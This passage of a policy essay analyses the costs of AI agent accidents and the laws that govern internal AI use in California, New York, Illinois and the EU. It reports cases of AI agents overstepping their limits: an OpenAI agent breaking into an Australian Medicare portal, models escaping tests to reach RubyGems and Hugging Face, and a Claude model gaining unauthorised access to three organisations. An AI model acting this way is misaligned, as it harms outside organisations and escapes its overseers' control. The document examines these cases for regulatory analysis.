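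The asteroid comparison is also imperfect. Astronomers need to measure the asteroid's path only once because the asteroid stays the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Evidence that one model is safe therefore does not establish that the next one is.

### Damage to outsiders

Another drawback of downstream defences is that other people have to pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to bear the costs of their own poor safety when they discuss races to the bottom, but for escaped agents they rely mainly on the potential victims' own defences. These positions are compatible, because a hospital needs protection from human hackers anyway. But the more a developer can count on everyone else's defences, the less it has to spend on its own.

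The team with the overnight agent shows how this changes a decision. The team loses about 23 hours a month to narrower permissions when *d* is one hour, and those permissions prevent a loss of 40. If half of that loss falls on outsiders, the company saves only 20 hours. Even careful managers will then keep the researcher's login if they consider only the company's interests, although the company and outsiders together would be better off with the narrower account.

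Something similar happened to the Australian government in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The agent was working on a health research task, Health Tech World reported in *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this was "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Emails and texts later revealed delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

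Albanese also said the direct effects were minor, so this was nowhere near a catastrophe. But Australia had not given the agent access to the non-public files and had no say in how OpenAI supervised it. This would be true whether the agent was working for OpenAI's staff or a customer. Whoever set the task stood to gain from the research, while Australian officials had to investigate the breach and explain it to the public.

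OpenAI did eventually bear some of the consequences, through bad publicity and the prospect of stricter Australian rules, but this could happen only after the government knew about the breach. A company that discloses an accident late postpones the damage to its reputation, so the incentive in premise 4 depends partly on rules that require companies to disclose accidents quickly.

The case also weakens a point in "AI as Normal Technology" about competition between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no straightforward reason to expect countries to race to the bottom on AI safety, because accidents would happen mostly at home, as they do with nuclear power. They treated cyberattacks on other countries separately, as misuse. But this was an accident on the other side of the Pacific, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted to attack Medicare.

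AI executives seem to doubt that caution is good for business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a pause so that safety research can catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have backed the idea. If slowing down were good for business, each company could do it alone. The executives may have other motives, such as hindering smaller rivals, but their position is what one would expect in the kind of race that Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation should end.

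### American laws on internal use

Narayanan and Kapoor generally want regulators to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, but they make an exception for transparency. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which they think would help however AI develops. Most of what American states now require for internal use consists of these kinds of measures.

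California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models that only employees use and the risk that a model may get around the company's internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The developer must review its risk assessments before it releases a frontier model or uses one "extensively" inside the company. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies (statute text reproduced by CounselStack).

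A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists amendments that made these summaries confidential and removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure rules. Other amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. At that rate, about 420 researchers would use $1 million worth in a day. A fine that size will not change how a company like OpenAI weighs speed against safety, although the publicity might.

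New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules on internal use as California's law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also requires developers to register with the state and renew every two years, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

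Neither law lets the state check independently whether a company's summary is accurate. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These audits will improve on a company's own account if the auditors can look at what internal agents have access to.

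Kwon and Casper wrote in January, before the summer's incidents and before Illinois acted. They found three gaps in the laws and bills they examined, one of which is scope. California and New York regulate "extensive" internal use without defining the term, so a company could disagree with the state about when its experiments became extensive use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate, has a larger gap in scope. It defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on deploying models that break the rules never applies to a model the developer keeps in-house.

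Another legal gap is that after a company assesses a system, it decides which later changes are big enough to report. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, even though each change was small. Anthropic and other companies already have the same problem with permissions, which can add up to more than anyone approved.

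The last gap is that regulators often don't know what to ask about. Under the Senate bill, the government could demand a model's code and weights, but only if it knew the model existed. Purely internal models normally don't get the user complaints and researcher tests that released products do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit detailed plans before testing a drug on people.

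These comparisons should appeal to Narayanan and Kapoor, because nuclear power and medicine are normal technologies. They should also like one solution that Kwon and Casper consider, which is to make legal duties depend on what a system does. The law would cover a system if the company relied on it for important work, if it had access to sensitive infrastructure or if it ran with fewer safeguards than usual. That is close to regulating power instead of capability, which premise 1 supports. The drawback is that the company would have to report these facts about itself. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but a model with the right password can do great harm with very little computing.

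Several companies have now published detailed accounts of what their internal agents did in the incidents of 2026, which partly addresses the worry that outsiders cannot see internal use. However, some of these accounts appeared only after an agent had broken into somebody else's computers, so a regulator relying on them would have learned about the internal use too late to protect the first victim.

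### The EU's research exemption

The EU can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Shortly before these powers took effect, the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

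Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use is disputed. Unlike California's law, the Act does not expressly mention internal use. It applies when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that a developer puts a system into service when its own staff in the EU start using it. The Act might apply even if staff there use only the system's output.

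Apollo Research accepts that the Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but considers this exemption narrow. It would cover a model that scientists built to simulate how a fruit fly moves, but not an agent that helps a company develop its next commercial model, because that research is aimed at a product. This reading seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid the law by describing all its engineering as research.

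The reading helps less with accidents during tests, because a company may test a model before anyone uses it for work. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. In September, lawmakers and legal experts told MLex (2026) that the law might need updating to cover risks from technology still in testing.

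The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Soares also says OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the Commission is right that the report was required, at least some duties apply during testing.

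The summer's hacks may decide whether developers can and will limit what they grant. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during Anthropic's security tests. By the end of July, the European Commission was already in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). Both handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

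Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal investigations in December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

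OpenAI's position looks weaker than the general debate suggests, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that hacked Hugging Face, was already a public product. The exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, so it should not cover tests of this one. OpenAI might reply that it tested a version modified to be less likely to refuse, and that this version was never for sale. That defence would be awkward, because the modification also made the model more dangerous.

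Even if the AI Act does not apply, other laws might. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, mentioned the EU's Product Liability Directive to Soares. Under it, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether an AI company should be able to say just that it did not want an accident to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one. The second approach would give companies a reason to pay for better sandboxes, because that spending would count in their favour.

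If the exemption covers the summer's tests, a developer will have stricter legal duties for a chatbot it sells than for an unreleased agent that hacks another company. The developer could then reduce its legal risk by keeping its most dangerous work at the testing stage for as long as possible. Such a rule would do the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor want, which is for regulation to make companies bear the costs of their own accidents.
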